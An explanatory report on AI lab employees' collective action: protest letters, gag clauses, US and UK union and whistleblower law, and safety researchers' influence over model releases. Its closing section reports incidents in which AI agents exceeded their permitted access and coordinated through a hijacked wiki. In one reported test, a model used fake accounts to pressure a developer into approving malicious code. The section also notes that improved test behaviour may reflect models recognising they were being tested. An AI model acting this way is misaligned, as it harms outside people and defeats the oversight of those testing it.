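On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

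- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture in which staff can discuss risks openly
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

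Six of the letter's 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company had just abandoned its harshest exit terms, so contracts alone cannot explain their caution. Current employees also had salaries, unvested shares and promotions to protect. The letter was a small joint effort, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many colleagues agreed with it.

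### Sofia Liguori and DeepMind's lifelong clause

Sofia Liguori tried several times to persuade colleagues before leaving. Breese recounts that Liguori, who worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 deeply troubled by Google's contract with the Israeli government. She wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles on internal channels, and by her account the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" because its policies prohibited "aggressive language". She also joined the effort to form a union at DeepMind.

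When Liguori resigned in October 2026, she spoke to the BBC about military AI and disclosed that her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Alphabet is worth about $3.5 trillion, so even a weak claim could ruin an individual who had to pay lawyers to answer it. Liguori concluded from her own research that no other frontier lab had a clause this restrictive.

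Her disclosure and another researcher's resignation that month led British colleagues to check their contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion, some referring to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). If many employees learned of the clause only then, it cannot have kept them from signing the letter in April. It more likely silenced people who had already left, or who took legal advice before leaving.

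Google said it would not enforce the clause against former employees and removed the lifelong restriction from contracts for new employees, but at first it left the restriction in existing contracts. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that workers wanted the wording removed from those too, because an executive's assurance still left them uncertain about what they could say. A spokesperson said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". An anonymous employee quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

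By 1 December, DeepMind was also looking at changing the old contracts, according to Steinhorn. She attributes this to Liguori's public campaign, and the timing makes that likely. Google, like OpenAI, could concede without losing much. Kokotajlo and Liguori had each already decided to leave, and each was willing to act before knowing whether anyone would follow. Their example made it safer for others to speak, but neither company gave up a product or a contract.

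### Reasons for staying out

Making protest easier and safer would not bring everyone in. Granovetter gives a threshold of 100 per cent to people who would not join under any circumstances, and some of those people at an AI company have good reasons to refuse.

Employees may hold back because they trust the founders to make a better decision than a petition would produce. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were more "Dario-pilled" than those elsewhere, meaning they had blind faith in Dario Amodei and the company's mission. This employee works for a rival and is a union supporter, so the remark is weak evidence of how Anthropic's staff think. Anthropic's leaders have also given staff some reason to trust them, since they refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 even though the government retaliated. The same employee said some people at Anthropic were becoming interested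 in organising, partly because they feared that its corporate governance would concentrate power.

Alex Turner's experience at Google is a warning against relying on such trust. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes a common hope that someone powerful will say no when things get bad enough. He tested that hope for months and concluded that "pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power", though he makes an exception for Anthropic. The two companies' records suggest that staff should give more weight to leaders' past refusals that hurt their own interests than to their promises to refuse.

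Other employees stay because they think the company would be worse without them. Turner acknowledges in an article for Transformer, a publication about AI, that some may want to keep steering their employer in a better direction. If a careful researcher leaves and a careless one takes the job, the resignation makes a dangerous system slightly more dangerous. This argument is strongest for people with real authority over safety, and weaker for someone whose work any competent engineer would do the same way. Liguori accepted a version of it for about eight months after she returned to work, saying there was value in "infighting from the inside". She decided she could no longer stay when she learned of Google's Pentagon agreement in April 2026.

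Wanting to influence a company from inside is a reason not to resign, but employees who stay can still sign a letter or refuse an assignment. If they protest openly, however, they may lose their managers' confidence, and with it their influence. It is hard to know how much influence a person has by keeping quiet. Employees who want to check their own reasoning could write down in advance which decision would make them speak up or leave.

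Some employees disagree about the risk. They may think a model is safe enough, that its benefits outweigh its dangers, or that the evidence against it is poor. Hiring probably makes these views more common, because people who think frontier AI is unacceptably dangerous are less likely to apply to a company that builds it.

Employees who agree about the danger may still want different things. Suppose two engineers both think there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. One believes the risk is lower if their own careful company stays ahead, while the other believes every additional competitor raises it. The first would oppose the pause that the second demands. Staff may also worry about different subjects. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry seemed more concerned about AI's threat to humanity's survival than about the military contracts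 that had prompted much of the organising in London. OpenAI's staff had an easier task in 2023 because people with very different motives could all support Altman's return.

### What studies of technology workers have found

Research on technology workers suggests that one protest can make another more likely. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) distinguishes social activism, which concerns a company's effect on the world, such as a military contract, from labour activism, which concerns pay, job security and other working conditions. Its regression analysis of an original data set found that social activism made labour activism more likely at the same company six months to a year later.

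Tan and colleagues argue that professionals want their work to benefit society and protest when they think it does not. Protesting brings participants closer together and into conflict with management, and some then begin to organise over their own working conditions. The labour disputes came later, so they are less likely to have caused the social ones, but both could have a common cause, such as harsh managers or a few skilled organisers.

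Google's history broadly fits the sequence, but more slowly. Employees launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, more than two years after the Maven protest and the walkout. DeepMind's union drive also grew largely out of concern about military uses of AI. However, the finding is about a later dispute over working conditions, and does not show that staff become better at stopping a product.

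Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 American organisers from 28 workplaces for about 90 minutes each. The organisers included engineers, customer support staff, gig workers and union employees. The researchers found that fragmented and unstable work weakened the organisers' position and made organising harder, but that they were still building communities and political awareness. The study recruited through social media, an organisers' chat group and a conference, so it mostly reached people who already saw themselves as part of a movement. The interviews are useful evidence of the obstacles organisers meet, but they cannot show why a worried colleague never joined. Insecure work is also a less obvious explanation of why highly paid lab researchers don't organise than of why contractors don't.

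Employers can also make it harder for employees to act together. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, examined 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They sorted employers' uses of digital technology against organisers into four tactics: watching workers, keeping them apart, bombarding them with messages, and replacing strikers' labour. Surveillance was the most frequent, with 33 instances across the three campaigns. These counts depend on what organisers and journalists chose to record, and the researchers did not search for employers' accounts.

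None of the three employers is an AI lab, but some of their tactics have parallels at AI labs. Google closed many of its internal mailing lists after the Maven protest, which made it harder for employees to find one another. The organisers who spoke to Steinhorn said DeepMind's managers initially told staff that unions were undemocratic, but they also described management as timid and reluctant to push too hard. A lab that depends on scarce researchers has more reason than a warehouse operator to avoid an open fight with its staff.

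Many of these researchers support the movement they study. Three of the four who wrote *The Future of Tech Labor* had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they withheld some results that employers might have used against organisers. Reiber knows Boston University first-hand from organising there. Tan, Mazo and Sum help maintain Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests in the industry. Their involvement gives them access that an outsider might not get, but it may lead them to pay less attention to workers who had good reasons not to join.

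In *The Perils of Delayed Conflict*, Redwine and Tan (2026) reflect on their own campaigns. At Twitter, organisers asked colleagues to put urgent complaints aside until they had won a union, even though they knew Elon Musk was about to take over the company. Redwine and Tan now think this was a mistake, because workers need small conflicts with management to build the trust and experience for larger ones. They based this view partly on the movement's most successful cases, which are weak evidence about small conflicts that led nowhere. But the view is consistent with the regression result and with Granovetter's model, since a minor dispute lets people see which of their colleagues will act.

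Open protest also shows managers who is willing to act. The roughly 50 people Google dismissed in 2024 were among the employees most willing to take risks, and in Granovetter's model, replacing one person with a low threshold was enough to stop the riot. A company that removes its boldest protesters in a small dispute may prevent a much larger protest later, even if the remaining employees are as worried as before.

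## What does the law protect, and can a union bargain over what a company builds?

American and British law both limit how employers can punish employees who act together, but mainly when the employees act over pay or working conditions. Employees who object to what their company builds have much weaker protection. Even after union recognition (an employer's acceptance, voluntary or forced, that a union bargains for a group of staff), a company that must negotiate over pay may refuse to discuss whether to train a model or sell one to an army.

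Staff can strengthen their claim to legal protection by asking for a right to refuse certain projects, because that concerns their own duties. Google DeepMind employees in London have included this right among their demands in a drive for union recognition, and they expect a ballot within months.

### Protected protest in the United States

Most American employers may fire a worker for almost any reason. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 makes an exception for private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop without first making a specific demand.

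The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, can order a company to reinstate people it fired illegally and pay their lost wages. It cannot fine the company, and cases can take years. Under a 1938 ruling, *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, a company may also hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over pay or conditions. Replaced strikers can then return only when jobs open up. Permanent replacement is a serious threat to ordinary engineers, but much less of one to researchers who are hard to replace.

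The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managerial employees, who form and carry out company policy. The Act still protects a scientist with a doctorate as a professional, but it may not protect a research lead who decides which engineers work on which experiments. The people with the most leverage are therefore the least likely to be protected. Mira Murati had no protection under the Act when she signed the OpenAI letter in 2023, and the American directors and vice presidents who signed the Google letter in 2026 probably had none either.

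### What an American employer must discuss

Once a majority of a group of employees has chosen a union, the employer must bargain with it over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished these mandatory subjects from permissive ones. Either side may raise a permissive subject, but the other may decline to discuss it, and neither may make its position on that subject a condition of reaching an agreement.

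In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company didn't have to bargain over its decision to end the contract, but did have to bargain over the effects on the cleaners, such as severance pay. The Court also listed "product type and design" among the decisions that affect jobs only indirectly.

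A decision to train or release a model fits that example closely. A union at an American lab could ask for a pause, and the company could lawfully refuse to discuss it. If the union went on strike over the pause, it would break its duty to bargain in good faith.

A union has a stronger case that a right to refuse assignments is a mandatory subject of bargaining, because it determines what an employee must do and what the company may punish. A lab could argue that such a clause is a way of controlling its products, and the question appears to be untested at an AI company. Even if the union won, the company would only have to bargain in good faith and could still reject the clause.

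The Alphabet Workers Union has operated mostly without bargaining rights. The Communications Workers of America helped set it up, and it admits Google's employees and contractors. Because it doesn't represent a majority of Google's staff, Google has no duty to negotiate with it on their behalf. Its members can still campaign together under the 1935 Act. They rallied for job protections in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

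One group of its members, contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Texas, did win a recognition vote, by 41 to 0 in April 2023. The labour board ruled that Google was their joint employer along with the outsourcing firm Cognizant, but Google refused to bargain and went to court. The workers never obtained a union contract with Google. They lost their jobs in February 2024 when Google's contract with Cognizant ended, and a federal appeals court declared the dispute moot in January 2025.

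### If staff refuse to train a model

Suppose twelve engineers at a non-union lab in California refuse to start a training run because they think the model will help amateurs make a biological weapon. They stay at their desks and carry on with their other work.

US labour law probably doesn't protect AI lab employees who act together to protect the public, partly because they aren't acting for themselves or their colleagues. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read the law's phrase "mutual aid or protection" broadly, but acknowledged that an action's connection to employees' own interests can be too weak for the law to protect it. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the labour board ruled that two nursing home employees weren't protected when they called a state hotline about patients suffering in extreme heat, because they had made the call for the patients' sake. The board's majority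 changes with the presidency, and its rulings often change as a result, so a later board might interpret the law more broadly.

The other problem is that the engineers have refused one task while still drawing their pay. The board calls this a partial strike and generally lets employers punish it. The engineers would be safer if all twelve stopped work completely. This rule is a particular problem for a research strike, because the strikers keep doing their lesser duties.

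Different facts could change the answer:

| Fact | Favours protection | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for refusing | The run endangers the engineers or requires excessive hours | The model may harm the public |
| Form of the refusal | They stop all work openly | They refuse one task and stay on the payroll |
| Position | They direct nobody else's work | They assign work to other researchers |
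| Public statements | They explain their dispute over working conditions | They attack the product and mention no such dispute |
| Existing contract | No promise not to strike | A union contract that forbids strikes |
| Conduct | They leave systems in a safe state | They delete files or lock colleagues out |

The row on public statements comes from a 1953 Supreme Court case, *Jefferson Standard*. Technicians in a contract dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court upheld their dismissal. Employees who sign an open letter calling a model dangerous run a similar risk if the letter doesn't mention their working conditions.

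Employees in real disputes often have mixed motives. If a lab dismissed half its testers and made the rest work through the night to meet a release date, those who remained could honestly object to both their hours and the quality of the tests. Their case would be much stronger than the twelve engineers', especially if they had complained about the hours before refusing to work.

Under section 502 of the US Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, which is rarely used, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment" are not legally on strike. A contract forbidding strikes therefore doesn't prevent them from stopping work, and the company can't permanently replace them as it could replace strikers. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger, so an honest fear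 alone is not enough.

Section 502 could help staff in a laboratory where an AI system controlled hazardous equipment. It probably doesn't cover a danger to the public, because the danger must come from conditions at the workplace. Engineers could argue that a model capable of killing millions of people threatens them too. But they would face the same danger as everyone else, wherever they were, and leaving work would not make them safer. A court would also want evidence that the harm was close, which is hard to provide for a model that doesn't exist yet.

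### What whistleblower laws add

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, and they need only reasonable cause for their belief. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

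These protections cover supervisors, whom the 1935 Act excludes. But they apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety researcher qualifies but an engineer who keeps the training cluster running may not. They also don't cover disclosures to the press.

An employee who warns about a highly capable model may have no protection under SB 53 if the model falls below the law's threshold for a frontier model. As enacted, the law set that threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of a larger model, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models.

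SB 53 protects people who report a danger but does not give them a right to stop working on it. An older California statute helps a little by forbidding retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if managers skipped a test that their framework required, an engineer who refused to continue might have a claim. This gives staff a reason to ask for precise commitments in those frameworks, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague one.

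Neither statute gives employees more power as a group than they have individually. Even if twelve employees each report the same danger to the attorney general, the company can continue the training run while officials read the reports.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover far more people than SB 53, including contractors, and would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make workers give up these rights. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Like SB 53, it concerns disclosure and would not give employees a right to strike over a model.

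### Compulsory recognition in Britain

A British union that an employer refuses to recognise can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body that can order recognition. The committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) describes the first two stages. The committee first decides whether to accept the application. Then, if the union and employer can't agree on the bargaining unit (the employees the union would negotiate for), the committee decides who is in it. A ballot of those employees usually follows.

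The Employment Rights Act 2025 made this much easier for unions. A government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), says that since 6 April 2026 a union no longer has to show in advance that most of the unit would probably support it. The union also now needs only a majority of the votes cast; previously, at least 40 per cent of the whole unit had to vote in favour. In a unit of 1,200 people, the old rule required at least 480 votes for the union. Now 301 would be enough if 601 people voted.

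Unions still have to show some support before a ballot. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Trade union law changes from April 2026* puts the required membership at 10 per cent of the bargaining unit, which would be 120 people in a unit of 1,200. The 2025 Act lets ministers reduce this to as little as 2 per cent, according to Thompsons Solicitors' *Trade union rights*.

The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* limits compulsory recognition to "pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to include other subjects. They can do so before or after the committee orders recognition, but the union cannot force the employer to agree. The American list of bargaining subjects is broader, since it includes other terms and conditions of employment.

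### The DeepMind union drive

Two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, had tried to organise Google's British staff before the drive at DeepMind. In *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, Unite attributes that earlier effort to the mass layoffs of 2023 and complaints about pay, reorganisations and disciplinary procedures. Unite's petition to Google's British employees asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, whose page on the case, *CAC Outcome* (2025), dates from November 2025. They cannot have won recognition, because Google said in May 2026 that it had no recognised union in Britain.

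The campaign at DeepMind had a different origin. It began in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Google's agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 gave the organisers a more urgent reason to act. On 5 May they asked Google to recognise the CWU and Unite as joint representatives of about 1,000 staff attached to DeepMind's London office. They addressed the request to Debbie Weinstein, a senior Google executive, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*.

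The employees wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American armed forces from using its AI. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists three further demands:

- the return of the promise on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds

Several journalists, including Lovely, wrote that DeepMind's staff had voted for a union, but Google told Fortune that "there has been no vote to unionize". *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) explains the discrepancy. The CWU had polled its own members at DeepMind, and 98 per cent supported the request for recognition, but nobody had balloted the staff as a whole. Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* dates the members' vote to April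 and the union dates it to May, though it must have ended by the time the letter went out on 5 May.

The 98 per cent figure is weak evidence of opinion at DeepMind. Union members usually want their employer to recognise their union, and the CWU did not publish the number who voted.

Google refused the request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months". Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the offer delayed the legal process by opening a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend.

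The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had passed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had listened to employees who wanted a union and to those who opposed one, and had "acted in good faith from the outset". On 12 November, nearly six months after Google's refusal, the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. The organisers emailed all of DeepMind's British staff the same day and urged them to vote when the ballot came.

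Stan reports that Google agreed on 2 November to let another union, Prospect, enter its offices and recruit among its more than 7,000 British staff. A new legal right for unions to enter workplaces had taken effect three days earlier, and employers who persistently refuse access can face fines of up to £500,000. Prospect hopes to win recognition later and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. These subjects are much closer to ordinary bargaining than those the DeepMind campaign has chosen.

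The committee normally has ten working days to decide whether to accept an application, according to Thompsons Solicitors' *Statutory right to union recognition (Section 1 and Schedule 1)*. That period ended on 26 November, though the committee can extend it. On 1 December Steinhorn said a vote of 1,200 staff was coming soon but gave no date. WIRED reported roughly 1,000 staff, in what it called product-focused roles. The two numbers may reflect different ideas of who belongs in the bargaining unit. Disagreement over this is a common cause of delay. The same CWU branch has been disputing that question with the company that employs the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff, and the committee had to schedule a hearing to settle it, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

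The unions could fail to win recognition. Kerr's *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* (2026) reported on 26 November that staff at the video game company had rejected recognition days after the launch of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. The CWU also failed at an Apple shop in Cambridge, where it applied for recognition in May 2025. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to it. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half of the office would vote, which suggests they are worried about turnout even though the law no longer sets a minimum level of support.

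### Would a research strike be lawful?

In May 2026, DeepMind employees in several countries were considering research strikes that would affect core products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly. There is no public sign that they have started one. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that Google could not afford a strike but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

British unions can call a strike or a partial refusal of work without employer recognition. They must first ballot the members involved and then give the employer notice. The notice period has been ten days since February 2026, according to the TUC, the federation to which most British unions belong. A successful ballot now authorises action for twelve months. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that at least half of the eligible members previously had to vote. The government planned to abolish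 that rule once unions could ballot electronically, so organisers who expect a low turnout would need to check whether it still applies.

British law protects a research strike better than American law in one respect. A union can call "action short of a strike" without its members losing their protection against dismissal, although the company may withhold some or all of their pay if they don't do their full job. But if union members start a research strike without their union's authority, the action is unofficial, and an employee dismissed for taking part generally cannot claim unfair dismissal. A secret slowdown would therefore leave staff exposed to dismissal in both countries.

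The strike's purpose is a bigger obstacle. A union is protected from lawsuits only if its dispute with the employer relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. A research strike to make Google cancel its contract with Israel would probably fail that test.

The closest precedent is *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, a 1977 Court of Appeal case. BBC technicians opposed to apartheid threatened to block the broadcast of a football cup final to South Africa. The court held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested, however, that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term exempting its members from work on broadcasts to South Africa, and the BBC had refused.

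DeepMind's staff have asked for something very similar, a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. But the law has become stricter since 1977. Parliament added the words "wholly or mainly" in 1982, and in the same year a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned in *Universe Tankships* that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer add terms about it to employment contracts. A union would have to show that it really wanted to protect its members' consciences and was not using the clause to end the military contracts. Google's lawyers would certainly quote the many public statements in which organisers have asked the company to end them.

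A dispute about workload would be safer. In 1993 the Court of Appeal allowed a teachers' union to boycott national tests because it accepted that the dispute was mainly about workload, though the teachers also objected to the tests on educational grounds.

British law also protects some individuals who refuse work because it endangers other people. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), an appeal tribunal applied this to a chef who said he had refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, and held that "other persons" includes the public. An engineer who refused to keep running a model that was helping someone carry out an attack might succeed on the same basis. The twelve engineers who refused to train a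 model would find that much harder, because any harm would be months away.

### What recognition would add

DeepMind's managers now argue that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which projects staff work on, according to employees who spoke to Steinhorn. The managers are nearly right about what Google must discuss, though the law also includes pay in general. But this limit is no reason for Google to refuse to discuss projects, since the 1992 Act lets the two sides bargain over anything they both choose. Google could agree to discuss an ethics body or a right to refuse projects, with or without a union.

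Compulsory recognition would therefore give staff no direct control over military contracts or the release of a model. Google would not have to discuss a right to refuse projects, although a union might be able to call a lawful strike to demand one. That right would be of limited use in stopping a project, because Google could give the work to employees who did not object. DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, and the bargaining unit would cover only London.

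The union would gain in less direct ways. Its representatives would have a right to paid time off for some of their duties, and Google would have to consult them before large redundancies. They would also meet managers regularly, and could offer to be flexible over pay in return for an ethics body. The staff's high salaries might help, since well-paid people can afford to give up a pay rise for something they care about more. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the aim was a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or even on Alphabet's board, though no British law would force Google to grant any of these.

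The ballot may be more useful than the bargaining rights. Employees who would join a protest only if many colleagues did usually can't count them without asking people to give their names. A secret ballot gives everyone a reliable count without revealing how anyone voted. If 700 of the 1,200 voted for the union, a worried engineer would know that most of the office was willing to defy management, at least in private.

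A defeat would be just as public, and it would generally prevent the same unions from applying again for the same staff for three years. A victory would be hard to interpret, because staff will vote only on whether they want the unions to bargain for them. Some may vote yes because they oppose military work and others because they fear for their jobs, and Google's managers would still not know how many of them would stop work over a model.

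## What power do safety researchers have when they find evidence of misalignment?

If a frontier model were misaligned, the company's safety researchers would probably find out first. They test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and managers rely on their findings when telling directors, regulators and customers that a system is safe enough to use. The researchers can therefore influence a decision without a union or a strike.

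Safety researchers can delay a decision and make executives take personal responsibility for it, but they cannot overrule the chief executive at either Anthropic or OpenAI. After public resignations over safety, the companies have set up a new board committee and invited closer outside scrutiny. There is no public evidence that a resignation has stopped a model.

### Four sources of power

Safety researchers produce the evidence about a model and write the assessments that executives rely on. They can also refuse to vouch for a system, or leave in a way that outsiders notice.

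Directors and regulators can act only on what searches for evidence of misalignment find, so the people who design those searches have a good deal of influence. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

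Researchers also write the formal assessments. Four of them wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report on the danger of sabotage by its own models, and two colleagues reviewed it. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, many of them graded with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". No formula produces these grades, so a researcher who insists on a less reassuring phrase can change the conclusion. The August report rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report.

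A company's promises are also more believable when respected researchers stand behind them. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation about the company's earlier safety policy, that it was an explicit commitment outsiders should hold the company to. Although these employees had vouched for the policy, Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with one that promises less. Researchers who no longer believe a safety claim can refuse to repeat it or to put their names on the next report. Their refusal hurts the company most when outsiders expect to see those names.

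Outsiders can take a resignation as evidence that someone with inside knowledge thought the situation was bad enough to give up a job over. The strength of that evidence depends on what the person knew, what they gave up by leaving, and whether there is a more ordinary explanation. Researchers often change employers, so outsiders learn very little when one leaves without saying why.

### Who signs and who can overrule

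Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on who assesses a dangerous model and who decides what to do about it. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Internal experts draft a risk report | Staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards |
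| Review | Colleagues comment on the draft | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the recommendation |
| Oversight | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the report after approval, and must approve it themselves in one case | A board committee oversees the decisions |

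Anthropic's exception applies when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create the same danger anyway. Neither company gives the researchers who found the problem a vote.

Refusing to finish a risk report would not necessarily delay a release at Anthropic either. The company publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, although it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the system allows Anthropic to announce that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

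The policy gives staff some procedural rights. Colleagues' comments on a draft go to the chief executive and later to the board and the trust, so a researcher's objection can reach the trustees, who elect most of the directors. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

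The provision most relevant to collective action requires Anthropic to show the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, about 4 per cent of its staff. If the public version left out something important, those employees would know, and each would know that the others knew. In most companies, the handful of people who see such a document would have to break confidentiality to find out whether colleagues shared their concern.

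At OpenAI, the advisory group tells leadership whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that the board committee had gained the stronger power to delay releases over safety concerns. These arrangements may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

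### Why this power is limited

A company needs only a few people to write and review an assessment. If the six who worked on Anthropic's 2025 report had refused, managers could have asked six others. Replacing them would embarrass the company if they were well known, but it would take much less time than replacing the people who can design a frontier training run.

Managers can also dissolve a team. OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, gave its Superalignment team a part in risk reports. Five months later the team no longer existed. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary of press reports, the company disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026. In August it dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Moving safety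 staff into other teams need not reduce safety work, and may bring it closer to the engineers, but it separates people who trusted one another and could have acted together.

Companies can remove individual critics even more easily. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by CNN. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false".

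The company also controls what outsiders learn and when. OpenAI's agents once took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to coordinate on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public. Any researcher who wanted to warn people in the meantime would have had either to persuade managers to publish or to break confidentiality.

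The hardest limit to overcome is that the evidence is usually ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have realised they were being tested. Both explanations fit the test results, but the first supports a release and the second is a reason to worry.

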